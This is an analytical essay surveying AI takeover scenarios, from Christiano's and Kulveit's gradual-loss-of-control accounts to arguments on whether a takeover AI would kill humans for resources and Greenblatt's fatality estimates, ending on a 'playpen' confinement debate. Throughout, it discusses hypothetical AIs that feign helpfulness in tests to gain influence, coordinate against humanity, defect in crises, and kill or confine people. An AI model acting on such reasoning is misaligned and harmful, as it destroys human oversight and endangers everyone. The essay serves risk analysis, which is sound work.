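Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power future AI will need, partly by comparing it with the human brain. He deliberately assumed that this AI would arrive early, around 2036. That date no longer looks especially early, since the median forecasts Kokotajlo and Lifland made in January 2026 both fall before it.

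If human-level AI arrives earlier, its training run will probably be smaller. In a footnote about Agent-4, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors suppose that reaching human performance takes about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 250 times less than Karnofsky assumed. With that figure, Karnofsky's formula gives 1.3 million copies of the AI, or about one for every 4,000 people of working age.

But a company with many data centres has far more computing power than any one training run uses. The same footnote gives OpenBrain a total of 4 × 10²² FLOP per second, enough to run 400 million copies if each needs as much as Karnofsky assumed. If each copy needed ten times as much, which is the authors' rough estimate for a human brain, OpenBrain could run 40 million. Copies may well need more than Karnofsky assumed, since leading models now often reason at length before they answer. In the story itself, OpenBrain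 runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people working at normal speed.

Those are one scenario's assumptions about 2027, and nobody has measured them. If they are right, the first AI workforce might number in the tens of millions instead of the hundreds of millions, and the size of the company's data centres would matter more than the size of its training run. The world's population, the other side of the comparison, has grown by only about 5% since Karnofsky wrote. His argument can still hold with a smaller initial workforce, as long as the copies multiply quickly afterwards.

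One reader objected that a developer might spend its entire budget on training and have no money left to run copies. The reply was that investors who had funded a speculative project would gladly pay the same amount again once it worked.

#### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason" and leaves the reason for later posts. This assumption matters more than any of his numbers, because 300 million copies with different aims would not act as an army, and some would report the others. He responds to the idea of a balance of power between many companies' systems by saying that what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans, but this is true only if the AIs are all on the same side.

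In the comments on the post, a reader asked why anyone should expect the systems to coordinate, when even a small difference between their goals might end the cooperation. The reply was that there is no clear answer, but that shared goals seem reasonably likely if developers build the systems in very similar ways, because the systems would then probably resemble each other more than they resemble humans. The case for cooperation is strongest for copies of a single model, which are identical when they start running. Even these copies would cooperate only if they had an aim they could pursue together, such as seeing as many theorems proved as possible. They would be rivals if each wanted to be the last one running.

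In the post, Karnofsky warns about what AI systems could do but gives no probability that they would try. He thinks anyone who accepts that they could win should already be worried, and should ask why such systems wouldn't be dangerous. A country's army could usually overthrow its government too, but most people accept this because they have reasons to trust the soldiers. His argument shows that people would need comparable reasons to trust AI systems, but not whether they will have them.

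### Losing control without a coup

Paul Christiano's March 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like" describes in two parts how he thought AI failure would probably look. It opens by rejecting the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

In the first part, the problem is that machine learning is very good at pursuing goals people can measure and much worse at pursuing the ones they can't. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. At first, improving the number also improves what it stands for, so everybody benefits from handing such tasks to AI. As the systems get better, they start to find ways to improve the number alone. A police force run this way could drive down complaints by hiding its failures and intimidating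 people who complain. People notice and correct some of these problems, but eventually the corrections also depend on AI systems that pursue measurable targets. Human reasoning loses its influence over where society is going so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

The second part of Christiano's scenario is closer to a revolt. Training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these will do well in tests because that helps them gain it. They spread through the economy and behave helpfully for as long as doing so serves that goal. Then, during a disruption such as a war, a large cyberattack or a natural disaster, some of them stop cooperating, and others follow. By this time people rely on automated systems too heavily to recover. No single AI plans this, and Christiano mostly doesn't specify what happens to people afterwards.

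The essay's scenario depends on people failing to improve their measurements fast enough. Institutions have always had this trouble. Schools teach to the test and companies manipulate their quarterly results, yet voters, courts and journalists catch many of these failures and force some corrections. Christiano worries that AI would widen the gap between the measure and the goal faster than people could close it. The essay describes what he expected if researchers did not solve the alignment problem, so it is closer to a prediction than the Sable story is, but it gives no dates or probability.

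"Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that even modest, steady improvements in AI could cause humanity to lose its influence, with no sudden jump in ability and no AI system plotting to take power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. When AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose out to those that don't. Governments come to draw their revenue from AI companies and can enforce the law with machines, so they need their citizens' consent less. AI systems also write more of what people read and keep them company more often. These changes strengthen one another, because economic power brings political influence and culture shapes what voters will accept. At some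 point people can no longer reverse them, even if they want to.

Countries that live off oil offer a partial test of the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. Their governments depend less on taxing their citizens, and many of them are not democratic. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need for taxpayers. But the Norwegian state still depends on Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army. AI could remove that dependence as well, and no country has yet been in that position. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the process could happen and would be an existential catastrophe, but they do not say that it must happen or when it would.

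### Sorting the ways everyone could die

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, try to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" Andrew Critch is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. By omnicide they mean an event that kills all or almost all humans. They sort such events with a short decision tree:

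- Did anyone intend to kill?
  - **No:** the omnicide is unintentional.
  - **Yes:** whose intention was it?
    - a state's
    - another institution's, such as a company's
    - that of individuals or a small group
    - an AI system's own

If an event fits more than one category, it goes into the one listed first. An omnicide also counts as intentional if the intention was to kill only some people but nearly everyone dies as a result. A war between two countries that killed everybody would therefore be an intentional omnicide by states, even if neither government wanted that.

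The authors wrote a story for each category. In the unintentional one, businesses leave their correspondence to AI by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People make friends with them and begin to debate whether they are conscious, and one country after another gives some robots legal rights. From 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. Soon they do most of the producing and consuming and make up most of the electorate. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops, so food grows scarce. People protest, but they no longer have the votes or the money to change anything, and robots kill those who turn violent. Most of the remaining humans starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

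The politics are the weakest part of this story. Legislatures would have to keep granting machines property and votes while their human voters were visibly losing out, and a single large country that refused could feed its own people. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a similar scenario in which governments stop needing human consent without having to give machines the vote.

The tree is certain to be complete, because every killing is either intended or not. This doesn't show how likely any branch is, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. The tree is useful as a checklist of the cases a safeguard might miss. For example, a reliable way to switch off a rogue AI would not help people starving in a legal robot economy, or the victims of a small group that used obedient AI to plan a massacre. In the categories for states, institutions and individuals, people decide to kill, so those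 events could cause extinction without any AI takeover. The race ending and the Sable story both belong in the tree's last category, where AI intends the killing. Critch and Tsimerman present all five stories as possibilities that people can still prevent, and hope that publishing them will build support for prevention.

### The scenarios compared

Robots matter in every scenario here that ends with nearly everyone dead, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, which people currently provide. An AI system that killed people before machines could do this work would soon stop running. Čapek's robots made a similar mistake when they killed almost everyone who might have known how to make more of them. The slower scenarios can begin with software alone, because people will keep doing the physical work as long as someone pays them.

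| Scenario | Speed | Number of AIs | Motive | Need for robots | Fate of people | What the author claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Control lost by the end of 2027, mass death in 2030 | Hundreds of thousands of copies of one model, later merged with a Chinese rival | Continued research, growth and influence | High, before the killing starts | Nearly all die | A best guess at one likely path |
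| Sable, as retold by SuperSummary | About three years from training to superintelligence | One system in many copies | Unintended preferences left by training | High, to replace workers who die | All die | An illustration, with only the ending predicted |
| Karnofsky, on Cold Takes | Not stated, possibly fast | Hundreds of millions or more | Assumed, not explained | Useful once the AIs have a safe base | Death, enslavement or confinement | A warning about what AIs could do |
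| Christiano, "What Failure Looks Like" | Gradual, with a possible sudden collapse | Very many, from many developers | Measurable targets, and influence in some systems | Low at first | Loss of control, the rest largely open | What he expected if alignment stayed unsolved |
| Kulveit and co-authors, "Gradual Disempowerment" | Gradual | Very many | No hostile motive needed | Grows as machines replace physical labour | Permanent disempowerment, possibly death | A warning about a possible process |
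| Critch and Tsimerman, unintentional story | Several years, from 2026 into the 2030s | A robot majority | Ordinary economic competition | Essential | Most starve | A possibility that people can prevent |

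## Would an AI kill people because they cost resources?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people die because they are in the way of the AI's factories, and the last people in the Sable story may die because its industry ruins the Earth. Endings like these rest on an argument with four premises:

1. People take up land and depend on energy and matter, including sunlight, air, water and crops.
2. A powerful AI has other uses for all of these, because more resources help with almost any aim.
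3. The AI gives human life no weight.
4. Nobody can stop it.

If all four are true, the AI will clear people away or let its industry destroy their habitat. Nobody disputes that people need resources, and a takeover by definition leaves nobody able to stop the AI. The dispute is about how much the AI would gain by taking the resources people use, and whether it would give their lives no weight.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the Sable story, gave a short version of the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He quoted Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Plants and animals store energy, so an AI that burned them could think and build a little faster. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he said he had not checked this for years.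 If he is right, all life on Earth holds about ten days' worth of the sunlight that reaches the planet. An AI in a hurry might want that energy, but one that had captured the Sun's whole output would collect the same amount in less than a thousandth of a second.

The Sun is a much larger resource. According to *On Eating the Sun*, it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth. Discover's *Our Next Billion Years* holds that life at the limits of technology would need mainly ordinary matter, so it could use almost everything nearby. An AI might take the Sun apart or build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures its light. Either would freeze the Earth, killing people even if the AI never attacked anyone.

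People often object that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares replies that humans don't yet know how to turn a cow's atoms into something they would find more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell dramatically after cars arrived, and many of those left are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them too, but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

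Soares was writing only about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and he added a line at the top of his post to make this clearer after readers objected. For such an AI the argument is sound, because with no reason to spare people, even a tiny gain would be enough reason to kill them.

### Space has better resources than Earth

Many people find it hard to believe that an AI would kill people for resources, because the Earth is such a small part of what is available. Asteroids contain plenty of metal, solar panels in space can avoid night and clouds, and the Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. A superintelligence could apparently leave the one inhabited planet alone and lose very little.

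In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky responds to "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would give up only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not send people $77 just because they would like it. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but being able to afford the gift does not give him a reason to make it.

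If an AI wanted to keep people alive, their bodies would need very little of the solar system's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could keep their sunlight by trading with an AI. Economists teach that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, one country needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and its less productive neighbour needs 50. If each makes more of what it is comparatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that the stronger country would gain more from the weaker one's work than from taking its land. After the car arrived, many horses could still pull a cart,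 but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight rather than a few power stations' worth. Yudkowsky says that companies will keep building harder-working systems because those earn more, and that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it. He cites OpenAI's o1 model, which found a way round a broken target in a security test when it could have given up. But persisting at an assigned task is very different from wanting all of a star's energy, and this is the weakest step in his essay. The step is easier to accept if many AIs hold power, because a single one that wanted to expand would be enough unless the others restrained it.

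People who make the objection from space are right that the AI could eventually do without the Earth. *Space races* follows an earlier paper in which the same researchers worked out how a civilisation could use a small fraction of a solar system to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. But the AI's first factories and power stations would be on Earth, because people built them there. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* made the same distinction, saying that the long-run limits are matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe, but that people and superintelligences could still need the same things in the short term.

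Christiano thinks an AI's industry would wreck the climate, which he finds more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. Almost all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, roughly 1/6,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If AI-run industry drew on nuclear power and doubled its energy use every year, in under 13 years it would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the planet would be tens of degrees hotter. An AI could avoid this by growing more slowly on Earth or moving its industry into space sooner, so sparing people would mostly slow it down.

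### How much would it cost to wait?

In a comment under Soares's post, Christiano complained that it contained no quantities. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between one billionth and one trillionth of the resources available to it, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt came to a similar view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in September 2025. He expects that keeping people alive, perhaps in shelters on a ruined planet, would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would probably use well under one billionth of its resources. Saving the Earth's environment as well would use more, though he thinks still less than a billionth.

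Waiting costs resources because the universe is expanding. Every year, some distant galaxies pass the point beyond which even a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could never reach them. The region still within reach has a radius of roughly 16.5 billion light-years, and its edge moves inwards by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so for short delays

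share lost ≈ 3 × delay in years ÷ 16.5 billion.

A year's delay therefore loses about one part in 5.5 billion, and a month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion. Both fall within Christiano's range. A month is also tiny compared with the time it would take to settle the galaxies. Aeon's *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not* describes a civilisation that takes over galaxies at a rising rate until about 19 billion years from now.

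Yudkowsky's similar figure, half a billionth, is a share of the Sun's light alone. It would matter to an AI that had only the Sun, but hardly at all to one that expected to own billions of galaxies.

The low estimate of what an AI would lose by sparing people assumes that the AI is patient. One that discounted the future by 5% a year, as a human investor might, would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4%, or about four million times one billionth. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal from humans. He also allows that an AI might neglect to spare people, because people and organisations are bad at getting round to very small priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and an AI might be too.

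Competition is a more serious exception. If several AIs were racing each other, one that was delayed by two days could lose most of its eventual share, even though the AIs as a group would lose almost nothing. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts that such contests would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

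### Is one billionth a little or a lot?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives a range of 1 to 10 billion. If there are 4 billion, each with a hundred billion stars, an AI that gave up one billionth of its resources to spare humanity would lose four galaxies, or 400 billion stars. Even if it were delayed by only a month, it would lose about 6% of a galaxy, or 6 billion stars, by the formula above.

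Whether an AI that cares slightly about people would spare them depends on how it weighs that concern against everything else. Suppose it values every galaxy equally, and values human survival as much as *k* galaxies. If sparing people means giving up four galaxies, it will spare them only if *k* is greater than 4, so an AI that valued humanity as much as an entire galaxy would still kill everyone.

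If the AI cares about proportions, going from one galaxy to two is worth as much to it as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. Losing four galaxies out of 4 billion then makes almost no difference to it, so even a very faint concern for people is enough for it to spare them. An AI that sets aside a fixed share of its resources for each of its aims would also spare people, provided that humanity's share is more than a billionth. An AI with a firm rule against killing would spare them regardless of the resources it lost.

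Christiano's evidence for generosity comes from humans. One trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on honouring gods that most of their members don't believe in. People seem to set aside small shares of their resources for things they care about only slightly. But they also clear forests when the price of farmland rises, even if they are fond of the animals there. Human behaviour fits both models, and no one has ever had to choose between sparing a stranger's life and gaining the resources of a galaxy.

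### Would an AI care even slightly?

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The AI might have acquired that motive in training. Other powerful beings, such as aliens it expects to meet, might also offer it something in return for keeping people alive. Greenblatt includes acausal trade, in which two agents keep a bargain without ever meeting because each predicts that the other will keep it.

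He then estimates about a 15% chance that a small motive would fail because of impatience, competition or neglect. This gives people a 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, chance of surviving industrial expansion. He raises that figure slightly because some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

This calculation depends most on the 85% chance of at least slight concern. One reader who commented on the notes accepted the general reasoning but put that chance no higher than 10% to 15%, and thought most of it came from aliens. Replacing 85% with 12% lowers the chance of surviving expansion from 72% to about 10%. The reader agreed that sparing people would take few resources, but reached the opposite conclusion from the notes about whether it would happen.

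Soares objects that an AI's weak preference about people would probably be distorted. He thinks making a very capable AI care about people even slightly, in a lasting way, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He compares such an AI to people who want both to preserve nature and to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might alter the animals until little of the original was left. An AI that cared slightly about "something like humans" might likewise replace living people with versions it preferred. Soares considers this moderately likely and counts it as killing everyone.

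Distortion is a real danger if the AI cares about what humans are like. The danger is smaller if the AI cares about what existing people want, because they could tell it that they don't want to be replaced. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI remakes people against their will, so he and Soares would describe many outcomes the same way.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests that an AI might also keep an older species in case something irreplaceable would vanish with it, or treat people well in the hope that its own successors would treat it well. Van Belle gives both ideas a "high" confidence level but admits that there is no empirical evidence for either.

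### Other reasons to kill

Resource use explains only one of the ways people could die in a takeover. An AI might also kill them because they threaten it or because it wants them dead. A very small motive to keep people alive could stop the AI's industrial expansion from killing them, since sparing them would take so few resources. Greenblatt doubts that such a motive would do much to prevent killings for the other two reasons.

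Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching everyone forever. A commenter replied that guarding every human with several superintelligences would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. Christiano agrees that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. But he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the danger from humans to less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

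An AI therefore has the most reason to kill people for the threat they pose when it is only a little stronger than they are. Sable starts its pandemic at that stage. In *AI 2027*, the killing comes so late that it hardly affects who wins. An AI might also hold back from killing because it still needs human allies. Rogue systems that try and fail to take power could still kill many people.

A positive wish to kill could come from training, which is full of material about people and might leave an AI with strong and strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the humans who happen to be alive. His estimates for the different causes, all of which assume that a takeover has happened, are these:

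| Cause of death | Effect short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the extinction cases | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including the removal of a threat | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion does not cause extinction. The last column adds up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects roughly 35% of people to die. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. Christiano gave a similar figure for a slightly different measure, a chance of about 50% that a takeover involves billions of deaths.

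### Half of humanity, or nearly everyone?

An average of 50% could mean that half of humanity is certain to die, or that there is an even chance of everyone or no one dying. The researcher John Clark Levin thinks the truth is much closer to the second. He argues that if the oceans began to heat up, people would fight back desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the resistance. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit the damage while they work, but deaths rise suddenly once they collapse. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill about half the passengers.

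He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses as coolly as Greenblatt supposes. When current systems defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and a future system in that state might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

Levin's overall forecast, which includes the possibility of no takeover, gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a tiny fraction live on in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. He calculates that about 89% of people would die if there were a takeover. That follows if the 8% of middle cases kill half of humanity on average and no takeover kills fewer than 1% of people, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. But some takeovers might kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the figure would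 be 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%.

Levin's argument about resistance also assumes that people would notice in time. In *AI 2027* hardly anyone does, and people have no means of fighting back by the time they have a reason to. A disaster can also kill a large share of a population without killing nearly everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, even though no one was trying to keep the rest alive. Levin is more convincing about deliberate extermination, because an AI that set out to kill everybody would have little reason to stop halfway.

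### What these estimates rest on

None of these percentages comes from a record of past cases. The physical inputs are the least uncertain. Astronomers can measure how much sunlight reaches the Earth, and estimates of the number of reachable galaxies differ by about a factor of ten, which doesn't matter much to the argument. The estimate of a month's delay is an engineering guess about industries that don't exist. Any estimate of whether an AI would care about people is a guess about minds that nobody has built, based on humans, present AI systems and general reasoning about how preferences form.

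The people who made these estimates acknowledge that they are rough. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. In a 2023 comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people. When a reader asked why the number was so high, he said it felt more like a third, and he later edited the comment to say perhaps 20%. Soares and Christiano each wrote in the same discussion that they hadn't thought about the question very much.

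Christiano and Soares did not try harder to settle this question partly because they think the answer makes little difference to what anyone should do. Christiano finds the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Soares cares most about the future that humanity would lose even if some people survived.

Another commenter told Soares that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that telling people they will almost certainly die, if the real chance is much lower, would be deceptive, just as it would be for climate activists to claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he had misled anybody, since he does expect a takeover to kill people, and he didn't think remote possibilities such as rescue by aliens should stop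 him from warning of a lethal danger. He is entitled to state his own view, but a reader who knows only the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would not guess that Christiano and Greenblatt, who also take the danger of a takeover seriously, think it quite possible that most people would survive one.

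## What if the machines kept people alive in a "city-sized playpen"?

In some predictions, the machines take over and then look after people in a "city-sized playpen", where they have food, medicine and entertainment but can't leave or change the rules. This is a confinement outcome, in which people survive but the machines decide where and how they live. The machines might do this to keep people safe, to keep them away from factories, and to stop them from building a rival AI. Keeping people alive would use a tiny share of a powerful AI's resources, so even a slight wish to do it might be enough.

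### Pets, zoo animals and patients

The comparison with pets goes back at least to *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a wheeled robot in California. Darrach also interviewed Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a founder of AI research. Minsky warned that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In the article, this is the best outcome Minsky hopes for after a disaster, though people often repeat the line as a joke.

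The article prints the remark as a direct quotation, so it is better attributed than many famous sayings. But Darrach carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot Shakey. He also quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and Minsky reportedly complained later that he had been misquoted. The exact wording of the pets remark may be no more reliable.

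The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the institute Tegmark co-founded. Three of them resemble the playpen. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In "Benevolent Dictator", everyone knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Tegmark imagines it dividing the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, but no sector allows weapons, hiding from surveillance or building another superintelligence. In "Protector God", the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that let them feel in charge. The AI has overwhelming power in all three, but people differ in how much they know about it and how they feel about it.

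Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows how confinement could come from kindness. His robots' only instruction is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They follow it so strictly that they stop people from driving, using sharp tools or doing anything else that might hurt them. Eventually people can only sit with folded hands, and the robots operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. The robots' inventor tries to destroy them but fails, and after his own operation he is delighted with them. In *Many Zeros Ahead*, a short fable in the magazine Communications of the ACM, kind robots protect humans as an endangered species, but the humans lose the will to live and die out.

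Near the end of *AI 2027*, all the humans are dead and the AI has engineered human-like creatures that are to people what corgis are to wolves. They sit all day in something like an office, reading reports of the AI's achievements and excitedly approving of them. This satisfies some of the AI's drives, presumably because its training rewarded it for winning human approval. An AI could therefore want something like human company without wanting the humans who already exist.

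### How many people would fit?

A single city would hold very few of the people now alive. The United Nations (2025) put the world's population at 8.2 billion and that of Jakarta, the largest city, at nearly 42 million. The UN figure for Tokyo is 33.4 million, according to the German statistics office, Destatis. Older articles often give about 37 million, and Straight Arrow News' *Jakarta bests Tokyo as world’s largest city* gives 37.4 million for 2018. The figure fell mainly because the UN changed how it draws city boundaries.

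A playpen with as many people as Tokyo would hold

33.4 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.4%

of humanity, and one the size of Jakarta would hold about 0.5%. If the machines set up a single playpen of this kind soon after taking over, more than 8.1 billion people must have died. The image sounds gentle, but it describes the worst mass killing in history with a small group of survivors. Levin, in the forecast described earlier, put a tiny remnant in a zoo in the same category as extinction.

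The population could also shrink without any killing. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before. The population would fall from 8.2 billion to 33.4 million in about eight halvings, or roughly 240 years if a generation lasts 30 years. The machines might enforce this, or people might choose it. South Korean women already have fewer than one child each on average.

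If the machines wanted to keep everyone, they could build about 245 playpens the size of Tokyo, or one very large one. Manila, among the most crowded cities in the world, has roughly 43,000 people per square kilometre. At that density, 8.2 billion people would need about 190,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Great Britain, plus farmland unless the machines had another way to make food. Hong Kong's Kowloon Walled City, a slum of tightly packed towers demolished in the 1990s, had about 1.3 million people per square kilometre. At that density, everyone on Earth could fit into 6,500 square kilometres, about half the area of the Tokyo region. So a city-sized playpen for all of humanity is physically possible, but the machines would have to build upwards on a scale that nobody has tried.

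Another way to save space is to scan people's brains and run the scans as software. A participant in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* thought this might be the way to keep humanity that takes the fewest resources, since the AI could build on the Earth at once and give people bodies again later. People disagree about whether those scanned would survive. Another participant, discussing the revival of frozen brains, thought a copy with similar memories would be more like a twin.

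### Would contented people still be unfree?

Suppose the machines kept everybody alive and happy. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would still be a disaster because people would be slaves. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On a more familiar view, which philosophers call negative liberty, you are free if nobody actually stops you from doing what you want. Pettit's theory also requires that nobody be in a position to stop you at will, even if they never do. Sparrow uses Pettit's definition of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it could interfere arbitrarily with some of the other's choices.

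Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax interferes with people's choices, but in a working democracy they can challenge it in public debate and in court, and can vote out the government. A pet has no way to challenge its owner's decisions, and even if it roams the whole house, it does so only as long as the owner allows.

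Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people living under a superintelligence would fail it. They would try to please the AI, as dogs try to please their owners, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

A small child is a difficult case for this theory. Parents interfere with children constantly, often against their wishes, yet few people would call childhood slavery. One reason is that courts and social workers can step in to limit parents' power. Another is that good parents use their power to make the child independent of them. The word "playpen" suggests similar control, but the people in the machines' playpen would never outgrow it. Even if adults were like toddlers beside a superintelligence, that alone might not justify its control over them, since patients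 can refuse an operation despite knowing much less than their surgeons.

A prisoner with good meals, a library and a kind governor is plainly unfree, because the walls stop the prisoner from leaving. The same is true of people in a playpen with a locked gate, and we don't need Pettit's theory to see it. The prisoner may even be better off than they are in some ways, since prisoners in a country with working courts can sue the governor and most have a release date.

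The theory matters most for a citizen under a benevolent dictator who never interferes with her. She travels and publishes as she likes, so she has full negative liberty. Pettit and Sparrow would still call her unfree, because the dictator could end this at any time and she couldn't stop him. That seems right as long as he might change his mind, because she will choose her words carefully and can't count on her children having the same life.

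Sparrow considers an AI that is certain never to want to harm people. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he holds that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it were designed so that it could not act against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. If its motives could never change, any mistakes in its idea of what people want would also be permanent.

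If the mere ability to interfere with people makes them unfree, though, hardly anyone has ever been free. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that a large enough group of citizens could always overpower the others, whatever the law says, and soldiers could too. A republican can reply that soldiers would first have to agree among themselves and that they depend on civilians for food and pay. These obstacles make a citizen's freedom fairly secure, if not perfect. People would have no such protection against a single superintelligence, so they would be much less free than citizens are now. Sparrow is convincing on this point, but less so when he treats permanent, reliable kindness as irrelevant to people's freedom.

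Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks a superintelligence could set the conditions of people's lives without coercing anybody, leaving their decisions to them. He compares this to the laws of physics, which people obey in every detail but which do not coerce their will. The comparison fails on the point that matters most to a republican, because a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, could be a ruler who might decide to treat people differently next year.

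### Is the playpen better than many people's lives today?

Some people would be glad to live in the playpen. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that a robot takeover would be good for humanity because people would become the robots' pampered pets. By the World Bank's count, about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Many live under governments that can imprison them at will, so they have little republican freedom to lose. Sparrow himself observes that many women and employees know what it is like to live at the mercy of someone else's whims. A person who is hungry, ill or afraid of the police could reasonably see a comfortable reserve as an improvement, and nearly everyone would prefer it to being killed.

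Sparrow accepts that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he rejects it as a goal. The playpen is clearly better than extinction, but people who can still decide whether to build a superintelligence have a third choice, not building it. They would need to gain something spectacular to make up for losing their freedom, and he thinks writers who list the benefits of friendly AI rarely admit that people would lose it.

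Being content in the playpen would not prove that it was good for people, because the machines could produce contentment directly. Williamson's robots do it with surgery, and the AI in *AI 2027* engineers creatures that approve of everything. Even without such methods, people born in the playpen might not miss a freedom they had never known. A better test would be whether people would have accepted the arrangement beforehand, if they had fully understood it and could have refused. Some of those 800 million people might well say yes, which would be a real argument for the playpen, but it would apply only to people who had the choice.

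### What would people lose if everyone survived?

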